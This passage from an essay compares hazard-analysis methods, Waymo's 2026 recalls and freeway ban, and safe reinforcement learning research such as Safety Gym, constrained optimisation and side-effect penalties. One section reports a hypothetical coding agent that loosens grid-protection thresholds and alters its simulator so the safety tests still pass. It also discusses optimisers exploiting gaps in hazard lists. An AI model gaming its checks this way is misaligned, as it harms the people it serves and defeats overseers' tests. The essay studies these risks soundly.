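| Nuclear reactor design | HAZOP, fault trees, FMEA and others | The only method to find the scenario of a real accident, unknown to the analysts | Electric Power Research Institute, as reported in an STPA primer by Leveson and colleagues |
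| Shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant, Canada | FMEA | More hazards and causes, none particularly significant | Song, in a master's thesis at McMaster University |
| Japanese cargo spacecraft | Fault tree | Every cause in the fault tree, plus others such as delayed commands | MIT and the Japanese space agency, with Leveson as a co-author |

Only the first two involve HAZOP, and both rely on a single accident as evidence of success. Song's thesis seems the most independent of STPA's developers, and its result is the most modest. One thesis can't show that the others are biased, but it is a reason to want, as Teikari does, more experience with STPA from people other than Leveson and her students.

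The spacecraft study gives the clearest account of overlap, but it also shows that overlap alone can establish little. If the fault tree listed *n*₁ causes and STPA listed *n*₂, including all of the fault tree's, then the number in common, *m*, equals *n*₁. The capture-recapture formula gives a total of *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = *n*₂, which would mean that STPA had found every cause. This is not credible, because the fault tree already existed when the STPA began, and delayed commands are the kind of cause that the fault tree was least likely to include.

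Leveson objects that the published comparisons often set experienced HAZOP teams against beginners in STPA, on very simple systems. She may well be right, and Teikari also rates STPA as harder to learn. But HAZOP's defenders say much the same about their own method. Leveson wants further studies of how well trained analysts perform, and she accepts that STPA may not be the answer for the process industry.

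### Whether STPA is more complete

The four types of unsafe control action cover the possibilities in one sense, since a controller either gives an action or does not, and any action it gives has a time and a duration. But an action is usually unsafe only in some circumstances. Five on-or-off conditions, such as whether the heater is on or the separator is full, make 2⁵ = 32 combinations for every action, and the analysts have to think of the five conditions first. The Moerdijk operator's action also had very little content, since a valve is either open or closed, whereas the conference assistant's "send a message" covers every text it could write. An analyst could ask whether the assistant sent a message too early or too late without considering what the message contained.

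The first stage has even less structure. People list losses and hazards by discussion, and every later stage depends on that list. If the developers of the conference assistant list only "the user loses money" and "the user misses the conference", then cancelling a relative's hotel room to free up credit on the shared card does not count as an unsafe control action, because it saves money and gets the user to the conference. Analysts can work out how the assistant might harm other people in the later stages only if someone has thought of that harm in the first.

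Daniel Jackson found gaps when he checked Leveson's worked example. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to carry out the last stage. Its goals include helping beginners who get stuck and letting reviewers check scenarios for gaps. This would be useful, though reviewers could check scenarios only against the control structure that the analysts had drawn.

The comparisons make it likely that STPA finds some hazards in software and human decisions that HAZOP teams tend to miss. They can't show how many hazards both methods miss, just as comparisons between paired HAZOP teams can't show how many both teams miss.

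Moerdijk would have been a hard test for STPA too. Leveson analysed the accident afterwards, from the Dutch report, so her findings don't show what an STPA team would have written in 1997. That team would probably also have believed that ethylbenzene was inert. With no reaction, the only gas entering the reactors would be nitrogen, which stops flowing once the reactor pressure exceeds the supply pressure. The team could reasonably have judged that a closed outlet was harmless while the reactor was heating, in which case it would not have written the first or third rule.

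A separate proposal of Leveson's might have helped more. She recommends that analysts write down the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and watch for changes that would undermine them. "Ethylbenzene does not react with this catalyst" would be an obvious entry, and a delivery of catalyst with a new composition would then call for a new test. A HAZOP team could keep the same list. Shell already had a procedure that required it to assess the risks of such changes, and an internal review gave that procedure a green score in 2013, the year before the explosion.

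## Driverless cars and conditions nobody listed

Shell's engineers knew what was in their reactors, although they misjudged how it would behave. The developers of a driverless car can't know what it will find on the road. It could meet a mattress, a funeral procession or a police officer waving traffic the wrong way down a street. In other respects, a driverless car is closer to a chemical plant than to the conference assistant. Its one kind of task is to carry people somewhere without hitting anything, and it can do little except steer, brake and accelerate.

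A HAZOP of the car would therefore produce a short list of deviations. For braking, the guide words give "no braking", "more braking" and "less braking", and an extra guide word for timing gives "late braking". But nobody could finish the column for causes. The car might brake late because of fog, because a parked van hides a child, or because its software does not recognise an overturned lorry.

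### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, an older standard for car makers, covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, such as a sensor that stops working. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise even when nothing has broken. Suppose a camera works as its makers intended, but low sun behind a traffic light washes out the image and the car drives through a red light. The standard calls the camera's weakness a *functional insufficiency* and the low sun a *triggering condition*. The insufficiency can also lie in the specification, for example if nobody decided what the car should do at a flooded road. Leveson similarly argues that an accident does not require a failed part, and the standard's guidance includes an example of STPA.

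ISO 21448 sorts the situations a car may meet into four groups:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A dry, empty road at noon | Low sun behind a traffic light |
| Unknown | Something nobody has considered, which the car handles well | Something nobody has considered, which the car handles badly |

The unknown groups can't have real examples, because anyone who could supply one would already know about it.

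Developers analyse how the car could go wrong in each known unsafe situation, then improve the car or stop it from driving in those conditions. They test the change in simulations and on closed tracks. If it works, the situation moves into the known safe group.

The unknown unsafe group is harder, since nobody can design a test for a situation they have not thought of. Developers instead expose the car to many driving conditions, in simulations that combine conditions at random and on real roads with a safety driver, and they keep collecting data after release. Each unsafe situation they discover moves from the unknown group to the known one, so a growing list of hazards can be a sign of progress. ISO 21448 requires developers to set a criterion for acceptable risk and argue that the remaining risk meets it. It does not require them to eliminate every unsafe situation, known or unknown.

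### The operating domain

Developers can also reduce the number of situations a car encounters. Its *operating domain* is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive itself, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. For example, a shuttle might run only on the mapped streets of one suburb, in daylight, below 25 mph and never in snow. Its engineers can drive down every street it will use, so the map serves roughly the same purpose as a plant's drawing. The speed limit gives one variable a normal range. They don't have to list the hazards of freeways or black ice. Like the separator's relief valve, the restriction also protects against hazards nobody wrote down, because a car that stays off freeways avoids every freeway hazard.

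These bounds are looser than a plant's, because anyone can walk or drive into the suburb where the shuttle runs, while things can enter a steel vessel only through a pipe.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes an empty robotaxi that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be impassable, but only slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions in which they were more likely to meet floods on faster roads. It could do this without waiting for a final remedy, which it was still developing in May. The restriction presumably keeps cars off some dry roads too, and it would not help if a water main burst on a sunny day.

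A car must also detect when it has left its domain. It can easily check its position against a map and its speed against a limit. Weather is harder, partly because bad weather impairs the sensors the car uses to judge it. Roadworks can be harder still, since the map may show an ordinary freeway lane when only a sign and some cones mark it as closed. Once the car detects that it has left its domain, it must reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over and stopping. Stopping safely is easy in a quiet suburb, but a stationary car in a freeway lane is itself a hazard.

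### How many miles without an event

Test driving can put an upper limit on the estimated rate of harm from unlisted conditions, even though nobody can count those conditions. Suppose engineers finalize their list of hazards, let the car drive *n* miles, and see no harm from an unlisted cause. If such harmful events occur at random at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper confidence limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* per mile.

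Thirty million event-free miles would therefore put the upper limit at one event per 10 million miles. American roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles of driving, so developers would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that unlisted conditions cause deaths less often than that. If one death occurred, the limit would rise to about 4.7/*n*, and they would need about 380 million miles.

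The calculation assumes that the roads, weather, traffic and software during the *n* miles match those of the miles to come, so driving in a suburb establishes little about safety on freeways. Software is the hardest condition to keep constant because developers keep changing it to improve the car, and in principle each change resets *n* to zero.

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows why. Its cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in its way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. As at Moerdijk, two sensible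 rules conflicted, here the rule to stop for a school bus and the rule not to hold one up. The problem did not show up in miles driven before the release, because the old software did not classify stopped cars this way.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and the company had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. Police had issued 12 citations by then, but there were no collisions. The update may not have been enough, since Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened an inquiry into school-bus violations, most of which happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

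Even when each fix works, progress depends on how many kinds of unlisted condition there are. Ten kinds that each cause an event once per million miles together cause one event every 100,000 miles, and fixing one kind reduces the total by 10%. A thousand kinds that each cause an event once per 100 million miles produce the same total, but fixing one reduces it by only 0.1%. In the second case, a developer could fix every problem it saw for years and barely change the rate.

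### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the incidents in April and May. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) covers those in October and November, based on a later filing.

| Dates in 2026 | Cars that entered closed lanes | What followed |
|---|---|---|
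| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Temporary limits on freeway driving, until Waymo improved its awareness of closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | New limits on freeway driving, then a software update in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | At least 8 | Another software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | A ban in California and a nationwide pause, both on 11 November |

In April the cars drove past signs marking the ramps as closed. In May they drove between cones, either because they did not recognise the roadworks or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The June update was meant to correct both problems and to slow the cars whenever they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June.

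On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

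On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide the same day, and that the ban will last until the company shows it has corrected the problems. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the cars had been using freeways in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas. Rides on city streets continued.

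Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that on 30 November the company was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime.

Anyone listing freeway hazards would think of roadworks, and in the terms of ISO 21448, closed lanes were known and unsafe from April at the latest. Waymo evidently believed that the June update had made them safe, but the autumn entries showed that it had not. A list can be complete at one level of detail and incomplete at the next. "Closed lane" covers all these events but is too general for an engineer to know what to fix. "Cones that the car drives between while avoiding something else" is specific enough, but there may be no end to conditions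 of that kind.

The other November recall is more likely to involve a condition nobody had listed. A Waymo car was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and there was a collision. Hand signals and blocked views are obvious things to list, but the combination is much easier to overlook. Waymo finished updating its cars for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

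Both recalls also show that an expressible rule can still be hard to enforce. "Do not drive in a closed lane" is as easy to write as a maximum level for the Texas City tower. But a program can enforce the lane rule only if the car recognises that the lane is closed, and the car must still weigh that rule against others, such as avoiding debris.

### The accident record

Waymo's accident figures are nevertheless good. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) puts the difference at 841 injury crashes. Together, these figures imply that Waymo had about 185 injury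 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

An independent study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

These averages are weaker evidence about freeway safety. Waymo began offering freeway rides to passengers in California only in November 2025 and restricted freeway driving for more than a month from May 2026, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on city streets. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Using the averages to predict the safety of today's cars again assumes that conditions haven't changed.

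Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane entries of October and November. This is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. If each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 11. The evidence is even weaker than this calculation suggests, because the entries are not independent. At least three of the cars entered the same closure, and cars that share software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, as seven of them did on 18 May.

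Waymo's handling of unsafe conditions had several gaps, yet its cars crashed less often than human drivers. A list of unsafe conditions can therefore be incomplete and still be sufficient, if the standard is to crash less often than people do. Reimer thinks that standard is too low for an expanding service, and wants robotaxis to be "magnitudes safer" than people.

### What carries over to an agent

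Waymo can tolerate gaps in its list partly because it chooses where its cars go. A developer can limit the conference assistant's tools and permissions, but this restricts it less. A car on a permitted street can still only steer, brake and accelerate, whereas an assistant with permission to send email can write anything to anyone. The assistant would also struggle to detect that it had left its domain, because no instrument registers when "sort out my trip" turns into a decision about a relative's holiday.

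Many of a driverless car's mistakes are also easy to see. Police officers and passers-by notice a car among the cones, and Waymo has its own monitoring. Some of the assistant's errors, such as charging the card twice, would be just as obvious, but others would look like success. If it gave the hotel the wrong arrival date, the log would show a message sent and a booking confirmed, and the user might not find out until the hotel had no room.

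Suspension works well for Waymo because it owns every affected car and could restrict the whole fleet within a day. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can restrict it at least as quickly, though it can't recall a model that other people have downloaded. Stopping partway through a task may cause harm. For example, an assistant that cancels a user's flight but stops before booking a replacement leaves the user worse off than if it had never started.

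The mileage calculation is harder to apply to open-ended agents because they have no fixed mix of tasks to sample from. If the assistant books 10,000 conference trips without a harmful event, the upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3 in 10,000 for similar trips, provided that someone would have noticed the harm. That limit is almost no help in predicting what happens when a user asks the assistant to settle a tax bill.

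Another advantage of cars, which may matter most, is that much of the harm they can do comes from collisions, whatever the cause. Waymo pointed out that even when its cars wrongly passed school buses, their systems for detecting people and avoiding collisions were still fully working. These systems do the same job as the separator's relief valve. The conference assistant can waste money, reveal a secret or offend a colleague, and these harms share no physical event that a sensor could detect.

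## Safety Gym and the cost function

Besides restricting where an agent may operate, as Waymo does with its cars, a developer can specify hazards in training so that the agent learns to avoid them. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, states this idea most clearly. OpenAI released the paper in November 2019 with Safety Gym, a set of simulated rooms in which robots do simple tasks among objects they must not touch.

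In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can, and its errors can do harm. OpenAI's 2019 release announcement, *Safety Gym*, gives the example of a factory robot arm that begins by flailing at random and could hit someone nearby. Ray and colleagues took their approach from safety engineering, citing NASA's safety requirements among other sources. They argued that making a system safe in practice means keeping it away from hazards, which are circumstances that lead to harm, and they proposed turning each hazard into a constraint on the agent.

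Safety Gym predates today's language-model agents and is now mainly of historical interest. *Safety Gymnasium* presents a successor with camera-only input, tasks for several agents and a library of 16 algorithms. The formalism has lasted better, and researchers were still testing methods for constrained agents on both suites in 2025.

### A robot with two hazards

The usual mathematical model of a learning agent is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the chances of what happens next depend only on that state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds costs and keeps them separate from the reward. The problem is then to

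maximise J_r(π) subject to J_ci(π) ≤ d_i for every *i* from 1 to *k*.

Take a robot that carries parcels across a workshop with a wet patch on the floor and some glass vases.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| π | The policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state | How the robot steers |
| *r* | The reward | 1 for each parcel delivered |
| J_r(π) | The average total reward of a run under policy π | Parcels delivered per run |
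| *k* | The number of costs | 2 |
| c_1, c_2 | The cost functions, one for each hazard | 1 for each second on the wet patch; 1 for each vase touched |
| J_c1(π), J_c2(π) | The average total of each cost in a run | Seconds on the wet patch; vases touched |
| d_1, d_2 | The limits, which a person chooses | 25 seconds; 0.1 vases |

Four policies might do as follows:

| Policy | Parcels | Seconds on the wet patch | Vases touched | Within both limits? |
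|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20 | 60 | 0.05 | No |
| Fast short detour | 18 | 22 | 0.5 | No |
| Slow short detour | 16 | 20 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Long detour | 12 | 5 | 0.02 | Yes |

The slow short detour is the solution, because it delivers the most parcels of the two policies that meet both limits.

The limits apply to averages, so a robot that spends 20 seconds on the wet patch in every run scores the same as one that spends 500 seconds there in one run out of 25 and avoids it in the rest. The difference may not matter for a wet floor, but it would for a reactor. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions that limit the chance of a high total, the average over the worst runs, or the expected cost in each state separately.

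A limit also gives the agent no reason to do better than the limit. Ray and colleagues consider this an advantage of constraints, because they think that for most safety requirements, lowering the cost past some point makes no useful difference. Such a limit is less demanding than the British offshore standard, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable".

### Why a limit is better than a fine

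A developer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each unsafe event. Ray and colleagues argue against this because nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that a fixed penalty doesn't ensure that the agent stays safe during training, even if the final policy is safe.

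OpenAI illustrates the first problem with a driverless car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that reckless driving completes 12 trips a day with one collision, and careful driving completes 9 trips with 0.01 collisions. At $10 a trip, careful driving earns more after fines if the fine is above about $30, so a $40 fine works. If the fare doubles, the threshold rises to about $61, and reckless driving earns more despite the $40 fine.

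With a constraint, the developer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training program adjusts the penalty for collisions, raising it while the car exceeds that rate and lowering it when the car is within the limit. Methods that work this way are called Lagrangian, after the mathematical technique they use.

Heavy penalties can stop an agent from learning. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cross a small simulated island without stepping into the water. After some early failures, it learned to shuttle between two or three squares near the start until time ran out, which kept it dry but meant it did not reliably reach the goal. When Mani and colleagues also gave it the distance from each square to the nearest water, it learned to cross. Constraints don't remove this problem entirely, because an agent under a strict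 limit can also learn to do very little.

### What the benchmark tested

Safety Gym has three robots: a point that turns and moves, a wheeled car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. The tasks are reaching a goal, pressing the right button and pushing a box. Each combination of robot and task has one level without hazards and two with them, so there are 18 environments with hazards. The hazards are forbidden patches of floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and the wrong buttons. The layout changes at random with every run, so the robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

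Each step with an unsafe contact added 1 to the agent's cost, and the limit was an average cost of 25 per run of 1,000 steps. The table shows results averaged over all 18 environments, relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that did not take the costs into account. "Excess cost" is the amount by which an agent's cost exceeded the limit.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
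| PPO with a Lagrangian fine | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO, ignoring costs | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian fine | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian methods almost met the limit, but they earned only a quarter to a third of the reward, and almost none with Doggo. Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam had helped develop specifically to handle constraints, enforced them surprisingly badly.

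Even an agent that met the limit could have many accidents while learning. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so at the permitted rate each could make 250,000 unsafe contacts. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained with standard methods must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. More recently, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that safety filters, which override actions they class as unsafe, can greatly reduce or even eliminate violations during training, with rewards that match or beat those of older constrained methods.

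None of this tests whether anyone can write the cost function. The simulator reported every unsafe contact at every step, so by the benchmark's own definition, the list of hazards was complete and every hazard on it could be specified. A safety filter also requires someone to define what counts as unsafe.

The benchmark's safety score depends heavily on that definition. In the easier goal-reaching environment, the robot can hit a vase without incurring a cost, while in the harder one hitting a vase counts as unsafe. A robot could therefore smash the vase in every run of the easier environment and still get a perfect safety score. Omissions from real cost functions have the same effect, but they are unintentional.

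### Do constraints only move the problem?

Ray and colleagues report critics' objection that their proposal, constrained learning, moves the specification problem elsewhere without solving it. Developers find it hard to write a reward function that captures what they want. Constrained learning requires them to write cost functions as well, and a mistake in those can also produce an unsafe agent.

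Nobody has to write the costs by hand, because methods that learn a reward from human judgements can learn a cost in the same way. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that separating "do"s from "don't"s makes the "don't"s easier to learn and reuse. A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies to both.

In 2019, OpenAI listed combining constraints with human preferences among its open problems. There is now some evidence that what an agent learns about safety on one task can be reused on another. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, had crowdworkers write constraints in English, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." Agents learned to interpret these on one task, then had to obey newly worded constraints while learning another.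 In a grid world, for example, picking up a key earned 3 points in the first task and lost 3 in the second. The agents earned up to 11 times as much reward as those using earlier methods, with violations lower by a factor of up to 1.8. Mani and colleagues also found that an estimate of how near a robot is to danger, learned on Safety Gym's button task, was useful on its goal task.

Both tests reused a known set of hazards. Yang and colleagues drew the constraints in both phases from the same set, and during training each sentence stating a constraint had a corresponding true cost function. Success shows that an agent can apply a known constraint to a new task, but not that it can find one nobody had listed.

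Striking a human is also an unusually easy example for a cost function, because it is wrong in nearly every task. Cancelling a hotel room is a serious mistake in some tasks and the goal of others. A cost function for cancellations would have to refer to what the user wants, so the dos and don'ts would no longer be separate.

The objection is therefore largely right, though moving the problem still has some value. A second team can review a separate list of costs, and a developer can add an entry without recalculating every trade-off in the reward.

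### What an optimiser does with a gap

Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans for a task, 50 of them unsafe, and a list of hazards rules out 45 of the 50. The list is 90% complete, far better than any of the separator teams achieved. Of the 955 plans it permits, 5 are unsafe, so an agent choosing among them at random would pick an unsafe one about 0.5% of the time.

An optimiser chooses the plan with the highest score. If one of the five is a shortcut that scores higher than every other permitted plan, the optimiser will choose it every time, so the risk rises from 0.5% to 100% even though the list is as complete as before.

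Real agents are somewhere in between, because they compare some plans but not all. If an agent draws *n* of the 955 plans at random and takes the best, the chance that it chooses the shortcut is *n*/955:

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 955 | 100% |

This makes testing less reassuring. An agent that compares 10 plans has about a 35% chance of never choosing the shortcut in 100 trials. If its developers then improve its search so that it compares all 955 plans, the earlier trials don't predict its behavior.

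Optimisation also makes it harder to judge whether a list of hazards is sufficient. How often an omitted scenario occurs depends on how well it scores and how thoroughly the agent searches. In an industrial plant, by contrast, leaving corrosion off the list doesn't make the pipes corrode faster.

However, optimisation adds no risk if a plan's score is unrelated to its safety. The highest-scoring of the 955 plans would then be unsafe with probability 5/955, the same as a plan picked at random. The danger comes from unsafe plans that score well *because* of what makes them unsafe, such as skipping a slow check. This is common, since precautions usually take time or money.

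Adding the shortcut to the list may not help for long. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes how an AI maximising a reward under a new constraint will often pick something very similar to the banned behaviour, and perhaps just as dangerous. *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three preconditions. The AI must be searching for whatever serves its goal, the domain must be too rich for anyone to describe every plan similar to a banned one, and the AI must lack a full definition of what people value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a person can check every square. Chess fails the third, because the rules define a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching the program's definition of good play.

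The same essay concludes that an agent should choose from a list of approved plans rather than from any plan that isn't on a banned list. Omitting a plan from the approved list makes the agent somewhat less useful but causes no harm. An approved list is therefore safer to get wrong than a banned list, but the optimiser could still find an unsafe plan that was approved by mistake.

### Two theorems about omissions

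Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of the result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, which all draw on shared resources, and an agent's objective includes only some of those attributes. If the agent's optimisation converges, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its lowest possible value.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the first two start at 2 and the others at about 6.8, for a total of 17.6, and the designer tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. If the system shifts resources evenly, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. Further optimisation lowers the total to 14.1,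 which is less than at the start, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and the other two at zero.

The result holds only if reducing an omitted attribute frees resources for the others, the attribute can fall far enough, and gains elsewhere cannot make up for the loss. An agent would have no such incentive to reduce an attribute that takes no resources to preserve. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model and finds conditions under which an objective can be catastrophic even if it includes all the right attributes.

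Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider agents that may be far more capable than people. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and whose objective is to reduce outages while passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would almost never do this. Marklund and colleagues point out that a developer can forbid any particular failure once someone has identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

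Marklund and colleagues' theorem says that a safe objective must contain at least *D*/*p* of information about people's preferences. *D* measures the gap between acceptable performance and what an agent would achieve with an arbitrary objective. *p* is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent can bring about the most attainable outcome if it tries. They argue that this minimum is impossibly large, partly because describing a single outcome might take terabytes.

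The size of the minimum depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose *p* is one in a million, acceptable performance is 0.5 on a scale where the best is 1, and an arbitrary objective gives 0.01. Then *D* is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The minimum becomes prohibitive only if acceptable outcomes are extremely rare or any given outcome is very hard to attain. The basic theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome provides no information about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues relax this only by sorting outcomes into groups, where one example provides full information about its own group and none about the others. The theorem is a good reason to distrust hand-written objectives for very capable agents, but it doesn't show that every safe specification is infeasible.

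It also covers only fixed objectives that score outcomes, not rules about actions such as "Do not edit the simulator", though an agent under such a rule might find another way to the same result. As a remedy, Marklund and colleagues analyse limiting optimisation, for example by keeping an agent close to a known, harmless policy or by stopping its training early. They prove that, with a suitable objective, some amount of optimisation does better than none.

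### Learning the costs

People may recognise hazards that they can't list. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) describes a way to learn a cost from recordings of whole runs, each labelled safe or unsafe. A neural network estimates how likely each step is to be safe given what came before, and multiplies the estimates. If the estimates for three steps are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.1, the run has about a 10% chance of being safe, and the method attributes the danger to the third step. It can handle hazards that depend on history, such as the one at Moerdijk, where the same heater setting was more dangerous after the flow had faltered and left some of the catalyst dry.

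Low and Kumar labelled the runs with a rule that they hid from the learning program, rather than with human labels. They showed that a program can recover a rule from examples, but did not test whether people would label correctly. People can also label only what the recordings contain. T2's owners would presumably have called most of their first 174 batches safe.

A cost function can also be learned from an expert's demonstrations through *inverse constraint learning*, which infers what the expert was avoiding. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the procedure, which needs a known reward function. The program trains an agent to maximise that reward, compares the states the agent visits with those the expert visits, and assigns a cost to states that only the agent enters. It then retrains the agent with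 the new cost and repeats the comparison. For example, if the agent drives through a flower bed that the expert always goes round, the flower bed gets a cost.

Inferring constraints from expert demonstrations finds a hazard only if entering it would have been rewarding. If the expert's tasks never made a shortcut through a flower bed worthwhile, the demonstrations give no evidence that the flower bed is off limits, and a later task may be the first to reward crossing it.

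The method also learns something slightly different from the hazard itself. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that under idealised conditions it recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, as well as failure itself. For example, a car heading for a tree at 10 metres a second that can slow down by 5 metres a second every second needs 10 metres to stop, so the learned constraint forbids being closer than that at this speed. A lorry that brakes half as hard needs 20 metres. Under the car's constraint, the lorry would count as safe 15 metres from the tree, when it was already certain to crash. The 2019 claim that don'ts transfer may therefore hold for a new task, but it doesn't automatically hold for a new machine.

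More recently, *ILCL* (2025) tested transfer directly by applying learned constraints in new, randomly generated environments. The experimenters gave every method the features relevant to the true constraint, so the methods did not have to choose the vocabulary, which Ladkin's critics thought was the hardest part. Learning constraints without any unsafe examples was still a research topic in October 2026, when *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) appeared.

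### Penalising side effects

A developer could also discourage large changes of any kind, without saying which are harmful. The best-known method is *attainable utility preservation*, which Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set out before building on it. The developer gives the agent several auxiliary goals that it doesn't have to pursue. For each action *a* in state *s*, the agent works out how well it could still achieve each goal *i* afterwards, written Q_i(*s*, *a*), and compares this with doing nothing, *a*₀. The penalty is the sum of the differences:

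penalty = Σ |Q_i(*s*, *a*) − Q_i(*s*, *a*₀)|.

The agent divides this by the sum of the Q_i(*s*, *a*₀), multiplies by a chosen weight λ, and subtracts the result from its reward.

Suppose the workshop robot has three auxiliary goals: reaching the door, moving a vase to a shelf, and filling the vase. If it does nothing, it could score 10 on each. Driving through the vase earns a reward of 5 but reduces its scores on the two vase goals to zero, so the penalty is 20/30, or 0.67. Going around the vase earns 4 and reduces each of those scores to 9, so the penalty is 2/30, or 0.07. With λ = 3, going around scores 3.8 and driving through scores 3.0. With λ = 1, driving through scores higher, at 4.3 compared with 3.9.

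One advantage is that nobody had to list "broken vase" as an unsafe state. But the auxiliary goals had to involve the vase somehow, or breaking it would not have affected them. The hope is that an action with large effects on many arbitrary goals will usually affect what people care about too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives this some support, since an agent that leaves the omitted attributes alone can't drive them to their minimum.

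Overman and Bayati identify three limitations of the original method. The agent must calculate how well it could achieve every auxiliary goal, nobody has a principled way to choose λ, and the method doesn't guarantee how often harm occurs. Their version accepts scores from any set of overseers, including smaller AI models, and adds η(ℓ − α) to λ after each action, where ℓ is the observed loss, α is the acceptable average loss and η sets the size of the adjustment. In their experiments on coding and text-based games, the rate of violations stayed close to the target.

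The adjustment needs somebody or something to observe the loss, so a developer still has to define harm, though only after it happens. This suits frequent, minor harms but is little use against an explosion, where the first loss is the one to prevent. Doing nothing may not be a safe baseline either, for example when an agent is halfway through changing a flight.

### Reversibility

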